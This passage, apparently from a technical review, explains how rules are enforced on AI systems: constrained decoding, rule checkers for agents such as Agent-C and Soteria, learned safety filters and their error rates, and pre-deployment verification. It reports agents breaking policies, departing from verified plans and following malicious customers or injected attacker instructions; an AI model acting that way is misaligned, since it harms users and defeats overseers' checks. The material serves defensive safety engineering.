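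The drawback is the number of states. Five road users with 84 states each have about 4.2 billion joint states, and real speeds and distances are continuous. Engineers therefore compute shields for a simplified model of the road, and the guarantee applies to the real car only if the model includes everything that matters.

### Constrained decoding for language models

A language model chooses tokens instead of movements, and the matching technique is constrained decoding. The engineer first compiles the rule into an automaton, a map of positions in the text with the permitted moves from each one. If the text can contain structures nested inside one another, such as brackets within brackets, the engineer uses a grammar instead. At every step, the software looks up the current position, sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero (this is called masking) and rescales the remaining probabilities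 so that they add up to 1. If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* and *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of each token in *A* is

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*s* in *A*</sub> *p*(*s*)

Suppose a model writes orders such as "dose: 4 units", and the form allows only whole numbers from 0 to 6. After "dose:", the model assigns a probability of 50% to "4", 30% to "8", 10% to "2" and 10% to words the form doesn't allow. The mask removes "8" and the disallowed words, so the model can't write them. Rescaling the remaining 60% gives "4" a probability of 83% and "2" a probability of 17%.

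The software can also rebuild the automaton from the patient's record. In the earlier insulin cap example, the wearer had received 5 of the permitted 6 units by 11:00, so an automaton built then would allow only "0" and "1".

Membership of *A* depends on whether the text so far can still become a valid output. This matters because tokens don't always match the words and numbers in the form. After the model has written "1", the token "0" would turn the dose into 10, so the automaton has to forbid another digit. In current tools, as Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Parser Already Knows*, a parser tracks the completed words and a lexer tracks the characters in the unfinished one.

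The guarantee has minor conditions. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) assumes that at every step at least one permitted token remains and that the model gives it some probability. The model must also reach the end of the form. If a length limit cuts the text off early, the order is incomplete and the receiving software should reject it.

### Masking a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens

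Current models have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, and the software must determine which of them are allowed before the model generates each token. If each check took a microsecond, checking a vocabulary of 128,000 would take 128 milliseconds per step, several times longer than a fast model takes to compute its probabilities.

For an automaton, the software can work out in advance which tokens are allowed. It tests the whole vocabulary once at each position and stores the results as a mask, a string of ones and zeros. A mask for 128,000 tokens takes up 16 kilobytes, so a form with 1,000 positions needs 16 megabytes. While the model writes, the software only has to look up the right mask, and it can reuse the masks for every later request with the same form.

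A grammar with nesting is harder to enforce because the software has to keep track of any number of open brackets. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) handles this by splitting the vocabulary. The software checks most tokens beforehand, because the position in the grammar alone determines whether they are allowed, and checks only the rest while the model runs. The mask depends only on the text already written, so an ordinary processor can prepare it while the graphics processor computes the next probabilities. The researchers report speeds up to 100 times those of earlier tools.

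Masking is now a standard feature of software for serving language models. Özgü and colleagues report that two widely used programs, SGLang and vLLM, include the masking library XGrammar, and that masking adds minimal overhead. Speed is therefore a weak objection to constrained decoding in a hospital, where a delay of a few milliseconds in writing an order makes no difference.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

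A more serious problem is that masking can change which of the permitted outputs the model produces. Suppose a model writes medication instructions for a form that accepts only a few set phrases. Without masking, the model starts with "Give" 90% of the time and "Withhold" 10% of the time. Only 1% of the instructions that start with "Give" are valid, because the model nearly always continues with an explanation that the form doesn't accept, while 90% of those that start with "Withhold" are valid.

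A system can get valid instructions by letting the model write freely and keeping only the outputs that fit the form. The share of all attempts that start with "Give" and end validly is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. For "Withhold" it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. "Withhold" therefore makes up 0.09 / 0.099, or about 91%, of the valid instructions.

With masking, the model still starts with "Give" 90% of the time, because both opening words can lead to a valid instruction and the mask removes neither. The software then forces the model to finish with one of the set phrases, which it would otherwise have done only once in a hundred attempts. Every output obeys the rule, but the patient is far more likely to get the drug.

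The mask goes wrong because it records only whether a valid ending exists. Correct conditioning also requires the probability of reaching one:

correct probability of *t* ∝ *p*(*t*) × *V*(*t*)

Here *V*(*t*) is the chance that the model, continuing freely after *t*, produces a valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this the "expected future grammaticality". Computing it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical.

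Özgü and colleagues give an example with a model that isn't biased toward any string. A grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. A model that picks each digit at random should produce each of these 17 valid strings equally often. With masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because half of its outputs start with 0 and 00000 is the only valid string that does.

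The distortion depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always picks the most probable one, the mask never changes an answer that was already valid, because each token in that answer is still the most probable after masking. Constrained decoding is then transparent in the sense used earlier. Many systems instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and the distortion in the example applies fully to them. A developer who tests such a model without the mask is testing a different system from the one patients will encounter.

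One repair is rejection sampling, which discards invalid answers and tries again. It gives the correct distribution, but in the "Give" and "Withhold" example it needs about ten attempts for each valid instruction, and it may produce none within a fixed number of attempts. Another repair, ASAp, lowers the probability of beginnings that have led to invalid answers. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, it ran up to 20 times slower than plain masking.

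Their own repair, SHIM, does most of its computation before generation. They let the model write 1,000 free answers for each grammar and recorded the position in the grammar at every token and whether the answer was valid. They then trained a small model to estimate *V*(*t*) from those positions. SHIM multiplies the probabilities of the permitted tokens by this estimate, so it can't let a forbidden token through. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, and its output distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one by a standard measure. The tests used database queries and formulas about computer arithmetic. A hospital would have to retrain the correction for its own forms and model, which takes minutes.

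*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask switched on and rewards it for good complete answers, so that it learns to choose openings that lead to good answers under the constraint. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

### Rules about sequences of actions

A grammar describes a single output, but many rules concern the order of several actions. For example, a nurse must check a patient's allergies before giving a drug, and a driver must look before changing lanes. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task, also need such rules. Three systems enforce them at different points between the agent's plan and its action.

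In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present a small language for writing three-part rules. The trigger is an event, such as "the agent is about to transfer money". The check is a condition, such as "the recipient is not a family member". The last part states what to do if the condition holds: stop, ask the user, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action. The researchers expect users to forbid different things. In one of their examples, a hospital might forbid an agent to adjust medication doses by itself, while a research laboratory might allow it.

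They also tested AgentSpec on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The rules change the motion planner's settings so that it looks for a different plan in the first place. For example, when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, one rule sets the following distance to 10 metres, the yielding distance to 15 and the overtaking distance to 20. The eight test scenarios were ones in which Apollo had broken traffic laws or failed to finish its journey, including running a red light and driving at more than 30 km/h in fog or rain. With hand-written rules, Apollo complied in every run.

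That result shows that the language can express the corrections and that the planner follows them. It is weak evidence about how they would perform in unfamiliar situations, because the researchers took the rules and the scenarios from the same earlier project on repairing Apollo's behaviour. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from the text of the laws alone, its rules prevented five of the eight violations. They failed in both traffic-light scenarios and applied the fog and rain limit only in the fast lane. Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds for agents that wrote code or controlled a household robot, but the researchers give no timings for driving.

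AgentSpec's rules can't refer to everything a policy mentions. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a shop's customer-service policy as AgentSpec rules, and 16% of tasks still contained a violation when the agent was Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. Rules in their own system, Agent-C, can cover earlier actions, the results of those actions and the data behind the tools. For example, one rule lets the agent open an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if that customer owns the order.

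Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, in which statements can range over all the agent's actions, and keeps a record of those actions. When the model finishes writing a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record and passes the record and the rules to Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. Agent-C discards the call if no continuation of the record could satisfy the rules, which is exactly when a run violates a safety property.

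After discarding a call, Agent-C returns the model to the token just before it and has the model write another. The model can still write a forbidden call, but the call never reaches the tool. For commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities, Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, returning to the earlier token instead of resending the prompt raised task success in the shop from 37% to 42% and cut the model's output by 40%. If repeated attempts fail, Agent-C issues an error message instead of a call.

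He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, start earlier still, with the agent's plan. Before the agent uses any tool, a language model writes a plan in the form of a flow chart, with a condition on each branch. A program called Dafny then tries to prove three things about it:

- Every tool call meets the conditions for using that tool.
- The plan can't get stuck halfway.
- Every path through the plan obeys the policy.

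In their example, a customer wants to cancel a flight. The plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The airline's policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. Dafny rejects the plan because one path cancels without this check, and the language model then revises the plan. The main tests allowed eight revisions.

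Checking the plan makes it possible to enforce rules that a monitor can't enforce just by blocking actions. Suppose an agent must read a file back after writing it. Blocking actions can't make the agent do so, as Schneider's seller example showed, but a verifier can reject any plan that would let the agent finish without reading the file back. The agent may still depart from its plan, so Soteria also checks each call before it takes effect and checks at the end for required actions the agent hasn't taken.

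The table compares agents with no safeguard to the same agents with Agent-C or Soteria. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| System and model | Tasks | Without violations | Completed | Time or cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B | Retail | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% | 333 s → 480 s, averaged over retail and airline |
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% | As above |
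| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% | Not reported |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% | Not reported |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 82% → 100% | 52% → 88% | $0.32 → $0.80 |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Retail | 88% → 100% | 46% → 90% | $0.37 → $0.64 |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Office work | 56% → 100% | 12% → 19% | $0.97 → $0.43 |

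None of these tasks involves medicine or driving. The airline tasks are about reservations, and the office tasks are about editing documents and managing files. Still, the two groups found zero violations with every model they tried. Agent-C also had none when simulated customers tried to trick the agent. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the malicious customer wanted 29% of the time without a safeguard and never with Agent-C.

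Both groups count violations against the same formal rules that their systems enforce, so an agent can score 100% and still break the policy if a formula misstates it. He and colleagues report that they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing their results.

Soteria's own results show that verifying plans barely reduced violations. On the 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents with verified plans but no check on each call committed 12 violations, compared with 13 for agents with unverified plans. The agents departed from their plans. Violations fell to zero only when the researchers added an ordinary gate that checks each call before it runs. Soteria also has a stricter mode that permits only the actions in a verified plan. This comes closer to making violations impossible, but it also blocks harmless actions such as looking up a second reservation.

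The gain in task success is less certain than it appears in the table. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer revisions of each plan, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec 48.0%, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

The delays these methods add restrict where they can be used. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria's planning typically added 2.7 seconds to each conversation turn, and sometimes nearly 8. Kamath and colleagues allowed Z3 up to two minutes per check. A pharmacy could accept delays of a few seconds, but a car that has to respond in a tenth of a second needs something closer to AgentSpec's simple conditions or a shield computed in advance.

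### Compiling clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines already contain many rules about which actions to take and in what order. *From Guardrails to Compilers*, a paper by Zheng, Chua and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and doctors in Singapore, suggests translating these guidelines into checks on every step an AI agent takes, from fetching a record to recommending a drug. This is the nearest thing to a design for enforcing the guidelines on AI agents, but it is still a proposal without a working system.

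Some clinical guideline rules are precise enough for a program to enforce. Cetuximab, a cancer drug, is contraindicated for metastatic colorectal cancer with an activating mutation in the KRAS gene. A program can store that as a forbidden combination of mutation, type of drug and recommendation. If an agent drafts a matching recommendation, the proposed system would replace it with a warning and record the event. In sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the standard three-hour set of treatments includes taking a blood culture before giving antibiotics. Like the airline's rule about checking for flown flights before cancelling, this requires one action before another, so Agent-C or Soteria could in principle enforce it.

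Other rules depend on the individual patient. People with severely reduced kidney function can't receive the standard dose of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, so the check has to compare the proposed order with the latest blood test. Zheng and colleagues cite an intensive care trial in which alerts tailored to the patient reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations. Doctors overrode about 90% of alerts that weren't tailored.

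Programmers could build on the languages that researchers have spent two decades developing for writing guidelines in machine-readable form, such as GLIF, PROforma and CQL. But according to Zheng and colleagues, none of these connects to a language-model agent's planning while the agent runs. They propose shared packages of translated rules, each tied to one version of a guideline, since some cancer guidelines change several times a year. Hospitals could test a package on past patients' records and measure how often it wrongly refuses a treatment (a false block) or wrongly permits one (a miss), but nobody has yet published these rates for such a system.

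The proposal is to translate only part of each guideline into rules. A cancer specialist may have good reason to depart from a guideline's recommendation when a patient has run out of standard treatments. For such recommendations, the system would let a doctor override the check by signing and giving a reason, and would reserve absolute blocks for firm contraindications. Translation errors are a separate problem that affects every method relying on written rules.

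### Well-formed doses can still be wrong

Even a perfect translation of a rule covers only the form of an output and the facts mentioned in the rule. "Dose: 1 unit" has the right form and stays within the insulin cap, but it is the wrong dose for someone whose glucose is 60 mg/dL and falling. An engineer can add a rule about glucose, but the guarantee then depends on the sensor. Likewise, an allergy check passes if nobody has entered the patient's allergy. He et al. state that the proofs for their own system hold only if its tools behave as described.

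*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how well checks of form catch invalid commands that AI agents type into a computer. Two exact checks, one for correct syntax and one for whether the named program exists, flagged none of nearly 2,000 valid commands but caught only half of almost 8,000 invalid ones. A third check, which compared each command's options with the program's help text, raised the share caught to 96% but wrongly flagged 10% of the valid commands. None of these checks could detect a valid command that was the wrong one to run.

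The form of an output does affect which mistakes a check can detect. Althoubi also tested ways for an agent to describe a change to a file. When the agent named the lines to replace and the file had since shifted by one line, the change overwrote the wrong text without raising an error in 99% of cases. When the agent quoted the exact text to replace, a mismatch made the change fail visibly. Similarly, a hospital order for "the patient in bed 4" applies to whoever is in the bed after a transfer, but an order with a name and date of birth fails if they don't match the patient.

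Masking can also hide a sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose a model writing an insulin dose assigns a probability of 97% to "40", 2% to "4" and 1% to "1". A gate on the finished output would usually receive an order for 40 units, block it and alert someone. A mask that allows only doses up to 6 would instead remove "40" and raise the probability of "4" to 67%, so the order would look routine. The software computes how much probability the mask removes, so a designer could have it pass the decision to a person whenever that share is unusually large.

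## The case for learned filters judged by their error rates

Shields, masks and proofs all need a rule that a program can evaluate exactly, and many medical rules can't be evaluated that way. One example is "never advise a patient to stop a prescribed drug". A gate that searches for "stop taking your tablets" would miss "You could leave the tablets at home while you're on holiday", which breaks the rule. It would also block "Don't stop taking your tablets without asking your doctor", which obeys it. A longer list of phrases doesn't solve the problem, because the rule concerns what a patient would take the sentence to mean. The gate therefore has to be a filter that uses a trained model to interpret language.

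Supporters of learned filters accept that these filters will make mistakes and want developers to measure them. They argue that an accurate error rate is more useful than a proof of the wrong property. Suppose doctors read 10,000 of a chatbot's answers, mark the ones that give unsafe advice, and compare their marks with the filter's decisions. This comparison would count the filter's errors whether they came from a vague rule, an odd phrase or a missing fact about the patient, while a perfect record like Agent-C's or Soteria's wouldn't reveal a misstated formula.

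Filters are also easy to fit to a new rule. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such tools, describes Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify conversations. It sorts a user's message and the AI's reply into categories that the developer has described in ordinary words. Without retraining anything, a hospital could therefore add a category for advice about stopping medication, and it could use the filter with a commercial chatbot whose internals it can't see. The survey also notes that Llama Guard isn't guaranteed to be reliable, since each classification depends on how well the model interprets the categories. The case for such a filter therefore rests on its measured error rates.

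The school-bus rule also depends on a trained model, which detects flashing lights and can likewise err in both directions. The car may drive past the bus if the model misses flashing lights, and it waits behind a parked bus if the model classifies lights as flashing when they aren't.

### Scores and thresholds

A filter normally produces a score instead of a plain yes or no. Ray, for example, asked language models to rate how likely a proposed action was to break a policy, from 0 for clearly safe to 100 for clearly violating. The developer picks a threshold, and the gate blocks every output that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also stops more good outputs. For a filter with scores between 0 and 1, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

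| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 12% |

Plotting the two rates at every threshold gives a trade-off curve called the ROC curve. Engineers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant output. A filter that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect filter has an AUC of 1.

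AUC is convenient for comparing filters, but it averages over thresholds nobody would use. Ray found three filters with AUCs of about 0.81 whose curves differed visibly at low false-block rates, which is where a working system has to operate. A buyer therefore needs both error rates at the threshold the filter will use.

There is also a limit to how good the curve can get. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that a gate makes the fewest false blocks for a given miss rate if it ranks outputs by likelihood ratio and blocks from the top down. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often violations produce the observed evidence than compliant outputs do. As Ray notes, no combination of filters or extra software can therefore beat this limit using the same information. Doing better requires new information, such as the patient's record or the earlier part of the conversation.

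### When violations are rare

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, 0.1% of them break the rule, and the developer uses the middle threshold, which misses 5% of violations and blocks 2% of compliant answers.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating answers | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Compliant answers | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

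Only 950 of the 20,930 blocks are correct, or 4.5%. Compliant answers outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so 2% of them is a far larger number than 95% of the violations. If *p* is the share of outputs that violate the rule, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

For half the blocks to be correct in this example, the false-block rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095%, or roughly one good answer wrongly blocked in every 1,050.

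A test set with many violations can easily hide the problem. If half of the items are violations, 98% of the same filter's blocks are correct, even though its miss rate and false-block rate haven't changed. A developer who reports the share of correct blocks therefore also has to report how common violations were in the test set.

The filter still cuts the number of unsafe answers that reach patients from 1,000 to 50. Whether 4.5% is acceptable depends on what happens after an answer is blocked. If the system suggests asking a pharmacist instead, about 2% of users lose a useful answer, which many hospitals might accept. If a nurse has to spend two minutes reviewing each blocked answer, the reviews take about 700 hours, and more than nine in ten of the reviewed answers are safe.

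The same counts can help a developer choose a threshold. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 stops 150 more violations but also blocks 16,983 more good answers, or about 113 for each extra violation stopped. Lowering it further to 0.3 stops only 40 more violations and blocks about 2,500 more good answers for each one. A developer who can say how many good answers they would give up to prevent one violation can use these ratios to decide where to stop.

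### Cheap filters first

Running a large model over every output is expensive and slow. Developers can save most of the cost with a cascade, in which a small filter scores every output, lets the clearly harmless ones through, and sends the doubtful ones to a larger filter.

In the example, suppose the small filter refers 98% of the violations and 5% of the compliant answers. The large filter receives 50,930 answers instead of a million. If it blocks 95% of the violations it receives and 2% of the compliant answers, the cascade lets through 69 violations, compared with 50 for the single filter. But false blocks fall from 19,980 to 999, and 48% of the blocks are correct. If the large filter costs 50 times as much per answer as the small one, the cascade costs about 7% as much as running the large filter on every answer.

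That 2% is probably too low. The compliant answers that reach the large filter are the ones that look most like violations, so it will tend to make more mistakes on them than on ordinary answers. If it wrongly blocks 20% of them, it makes 9,990 false blocks, and only 8.5% of its blocks are correct. The large filter also can't catch the 20 violations that the small one let through. The small filter's threshold therefore has to be low enough to refer nearly every violation, even if it also refers many harmless answers.

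### A guarantee from a finite sample

A miss rate measured on past violations only estimates the miss rate on future ones. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, turns this estimate into a guarantee by choosing the threshold from a set of known violations (the calibration set). The version that Ray applies to single outputs has three steps.

1. Experts collect *n* outputs that break the rule, and the filter scores each of them.
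2. The developer sets a target miss rate δ and calculates *k*, which is (*n* + 1)δ rounded down.
3. The *k*-th lowest of the *n* scores becomes the threshold. If *k* is 0, the gate has to block everything.

With 99 known violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new violation is the same kind of output as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, which has a 5 in 100 chance.

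This argument doesn't depend on how good the filter is. A poor filter gets the same guarantee as a good one but must wrongly block many more outputs to meet it, because its lowest-scoring violations score no higher than ordinary good outputs.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the experts might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a worse filter. With 18 known violations and *k* = 1, the average miss rate is 1 in 19, or 5.3%. But there is a 15% chance (0.9<sup>18</sup>) that none of the 18 comes from the lowest-scoring tenth of all violations, in which case the gate will miss more than 10% of violations.

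The guarantee depends on the assumption that future violations resemble those in the calibration set. Statisticians call the two groups exchangeable if shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A new drug, a different group of patients or an update to the chatbot could make the assumption false. Deliberately rewording violations also raises miss rates, and a guarantee calibrated on ordinary violations doesn't cover this.

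The assumption is hardest to meet when violations are rare. Since *k* must be at least 1, the lowest miss rate that *n* violations can certify is 1/(*n* + 1). A developer therefore needs 19 violations to certify 5%, 99 to certify 1% and 999 to certify 0.1%. Tasks with many steps need a stricter target at each step. If one answer in 1,000 breaks the rule, doctors would have to read about a million answers to find 999 violations. Writing violations by hand or borrowing them from a public test set would be much quicker, but those examples may not resemble the violations that occur in use.

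### Ray's test of 23 filters

Ray applied the method to 23 filters, including open and commercial language models and dedicated safety models. The 132 test items came from AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents that handle banking, messages, travel and office work. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were instructions that an attacker wanted the agent to follow. The filters' AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Larger models weren't consistently better, although 132 items are too few to rank the filters reliably.

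Ray repeatedly split the items in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. Half of 35 violations is about 18, so the lowest miss rate the method could certify was 1 in 19, or 5.3%. This was above the 5% target, so *k* was 0 and all 23 filters had to block everything.

With a target of 10%, *k* was 1, which put the threshold at the score of the least suspicious violation in the calibration half. Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, then missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the good items. With a target of 20%, it missed about 14% of violations, but the sample was so small that Ray could not rule out a true miss rate of 26%.

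A larger calibration set would solve the problem at 5%, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the false blocks. Ray also tested eight models on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. With a target of 10%, they blocked between 32% and 84% of the harmless tasks because they gave similar scores to too many harmful and harmless tasks.

In the filters' defence, most were general-purpose models working from one short prompt, with no training on the policy. In the AgentDojo test, they also received only the text of each instruction, without the events that led up to it. The same request to send money, word for word, may be fine if it comes from the account holder and a violation if it comes from a stranger's email.

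Ray tested the effect of this missing context with 123 pairs of identical actions, one instructed by the user and the other by an untrusted source. Without the source of the instruction, a filter could distinguish them only by chance. When the prompt included the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised action the higher risk score in 116 pairs and the lower score in one. A model with 3 billion parameters gave equal scores in 108 pairs, so the information helps only if the filter is capable enough to use it.

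The 7-billion-parameter model also did well on 60 labelled tool calls that Ray put together. With a 10% target, it missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of good calls. The set is small and hand-picked, but the result shows that a filter can meet a target without blocking most good outputs.

An error rate measured on one kind of violation may be badly wrong for another. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of the violations among the 60 tool calls and 46% of those from AgentDojo, with false-block rates of 9% and 10%. Ray explains that the model classifies harmful content, and that this skill only partly transfers to detecting breaches of an agent's policy. All of these rates were also measured on fixed items, whereas in a running system a block can change what the agent proposes next.

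### Filters on medical text

General-purpose filters have done much better on medical questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports tests of the smallest Llama Guard 3 model and ShieldGemma-2B, a similar filter from Google. Both blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries (64 queries), while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%.

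That difference matters a great deal when harmful queries are rare. If one query in 1,000 were harmful, about 7% of ShieldGemma's blocks would be correct, compared with 1.5% of Llama Guard's. ShieldGemma would block about 13,000 harmless queries in a million, and Llama Guard about 64,000.

The researchers used both filters as input gates, which screened each question before it reached the chatbot. The results therefore don't measure how well the filters would catch an unsafe answer to a harmless question. For example, a parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and the chatbot might reply with ten times the right dose.

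Checking the output itself is harder, and drug-safety reports offer a useful comparison of ways to do it. The preprint *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes work with the drug company GSK on a language model that translates Japanese reports of side effects into English. *Scientific Reports* published a later version, *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*, in July 2025. In the preprint, experts who reviewed 210 translations found errors in drug names in 59% and errors in the side effects in 66%.

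The most successful check was a fixed rule rather than a trained filter. It looks up drug names in a dictionary and flags any name that appears in the Japanese report or the English translation but not in both. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name the model had invented. It doesn't recognise misspelled names, so it can miss a misspelling if the translation also spells the drug correctly elsewhere. A similar check for side effects was much noisier and left many terms unmatched even in translations by people. Hakim and colleagues suggest this is because the names of side effects contain more ordinary words.

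To catch problems that a dictionary can't detect, the researchers added two scores based on the language model. The first measures how much a document differs from the reports the model was trained on, so that the system can reject files that aren't side-effect reports. This score had an AUC of 0.80, but the test included only 25 unsuitable texts, more than half of them Wikipedia articles.

The second score measures how uncertain the model is about each token it writes. If *p*(*t*) is the probability of token *t*, the score is the entropy −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*), which is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Hakim and colleagues averaged the score over each case and found that the more accurate translations had higher entropy, the opposite of what would be expected if uncertainty signalled errors. They suggest that the model may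 be more confident about the cases it is more likely to get wrong. A gate that blocked the most uncertain translations would have tended to stop the better ones.

This is good evidence against using a generator's own confidence as a safety check. It is weaker evidence against filters that learn from labelled violations, because entropy measures only how predictable the next token is, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong drug name.

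In *CareGuardAI*, Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system for answering patients' questions that relies on trained models at every stage. A small model first sorts the question into one of six risk categories. If important facts are missing, the system prompts the patient for details such as pregnancy, age or the severity of symptoms. It then selects instructions for the chatbot, such as "do not prescribe". The chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, writes an answer, and two copies of a mid-sized language model score it from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and the other for false or unsupported claims. The system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it requests a rewrite, up to three times. If no rewrite passes, it returns advice to see a health professional.

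The first stage alone cut the share of answers that gave unsafe advice from 19.7% to 2.8% on 466 risky questions from the PatientSafeBench test set. For prescription requests, the share fell from 57.7% to 11.3%. These gains came before either filter had scored an answer, so they are evidence for giving the chatbot better instructions, not for filtering its output.

The full system released answers to between 98.7% and 99.8% of the questions in three test sets, and fewer than 2% needed a rewrite. Without the extra stages, between 60% and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's answers met the same standard.

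However, the researchers graded the system with the same scores that decided whether to release an answer. An unsafe answer that the filters missed therefore counted as a success, so the release rate doesn't measure the miss rate. The researchers tested the filter for false claims separately, on 200 medical questions with known true and false answers, and its AUC was 0.77. This means it ranked a false answer as less risky than a true one in almost a quarter of pairs, so passing the filter can't show that 99% of the released answers are reliable.

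The false-block rate is also unknown, because Nasarian and colleagues didn't report results for a separate set of harmless questions. They acknowledge that the system may refer too many low-risk questions to doctors, and that no clinician oversees its decisions. The system takes an average of 13.8 seconds per question, which is fast enough for written advice but far too slow for a car.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to label violations. A woman six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini tells her to consult her healthcare provider, explains that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure), and warns against regular or high doses. The researchers classify this as a high-risk answer that prescribes medication. Their own system tells her that aspirin is sometimes used in pregnancy and refers her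 to her obstetrician or midwife, but leaves out why it is used and the warning about doses. Some doctors might well prefer the first answer, and the same filter would have had different error rates if they had labelled the test set.

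## The case for verifying the model before it is deployed

A gate is a separate piece of software, and it protects people only while it is running and set up correctly. A hospital's gate may time out when too many requests arrive at once, and it may be set to let outputs through when that happens. A technician may load the wrong patient's dose limit. If a developer has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download the model and run it without a gate. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, give this last problem as a reason to check the model itself. Every copy of the weights has the same properties, so nobody can switch them off.

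Checking the model in advance also removes the time pressure. A runtime check in a car has perhaps a tenth of a second for each decision, while a verifier can run for days before release. If the verifier finds a fault, the developer can retrain the model before any patient depends on it. A buyer can also repeat the check on the same weights instead of trusting the seller's report.

The disadvantage is that the proof covers only those exact weights. The developer has to verify the model again after every retraining, whereas a Simplex checker's proof doesn't require this. The proof also doesn't cover a verified model that someone downloads and trains further.

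The main obstacle is the number of possible outputs. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens at each step, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible outputs after only 20 steps, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need 10<sup>91</sup> seconds. Testing a sample is feasible but can miss rare failures. If a model breaks a rule in one out of 1,000 answers to some question, a tester who draws 1,000 answers still has a 37% chance of seeing no violation. A verifier therefore has to check huge numbers of cases together. Researchers do this one way for networks with numerical inputs and outputs, and another way for language models.

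### Checking a whole region of inputs

For a network that computes a dose or a steering angle, the verifier checks whether the output stays within a given set for all inputs in a given region. It can return a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the rule), or no answer because time ran out.

Such a network consists of many units called neurons. In the most common kind, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. The following invented network uses two neurons to propose an insulin dose. Its input *x* is how far the wearer's glucose is above target, in units of 50 mg/dL, and ranges from 0 to 5.

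- *h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x* − 1)
- *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x* − 3)
- dose = 2*h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub>

The dose is zero up to *x* = 1, climbs to 4 units at *x* = 3 and stays there. Suppose a rule forbids the network from ever proposing more than 4.5 units. With one input, we could check this on a graph, but a real network has too many inputs to plot.

The verifier instead pushes the whole input range through the network, a method called bound propagation. The simplest form tracks the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Here *h*<sub>1</sub> lies between 0 and 4, and *h*<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 2. The upper bound on the dose is therefore 2 × 4 − 2 × 0 = 8 units, which is too high to prove the rule. The bound is loose because it combines the highest *h*<sub>1</sub>, which occurs at *x* = 5, with the lowest *h*<sub>2</sub>, which occurs only when *x* is 3 or less.

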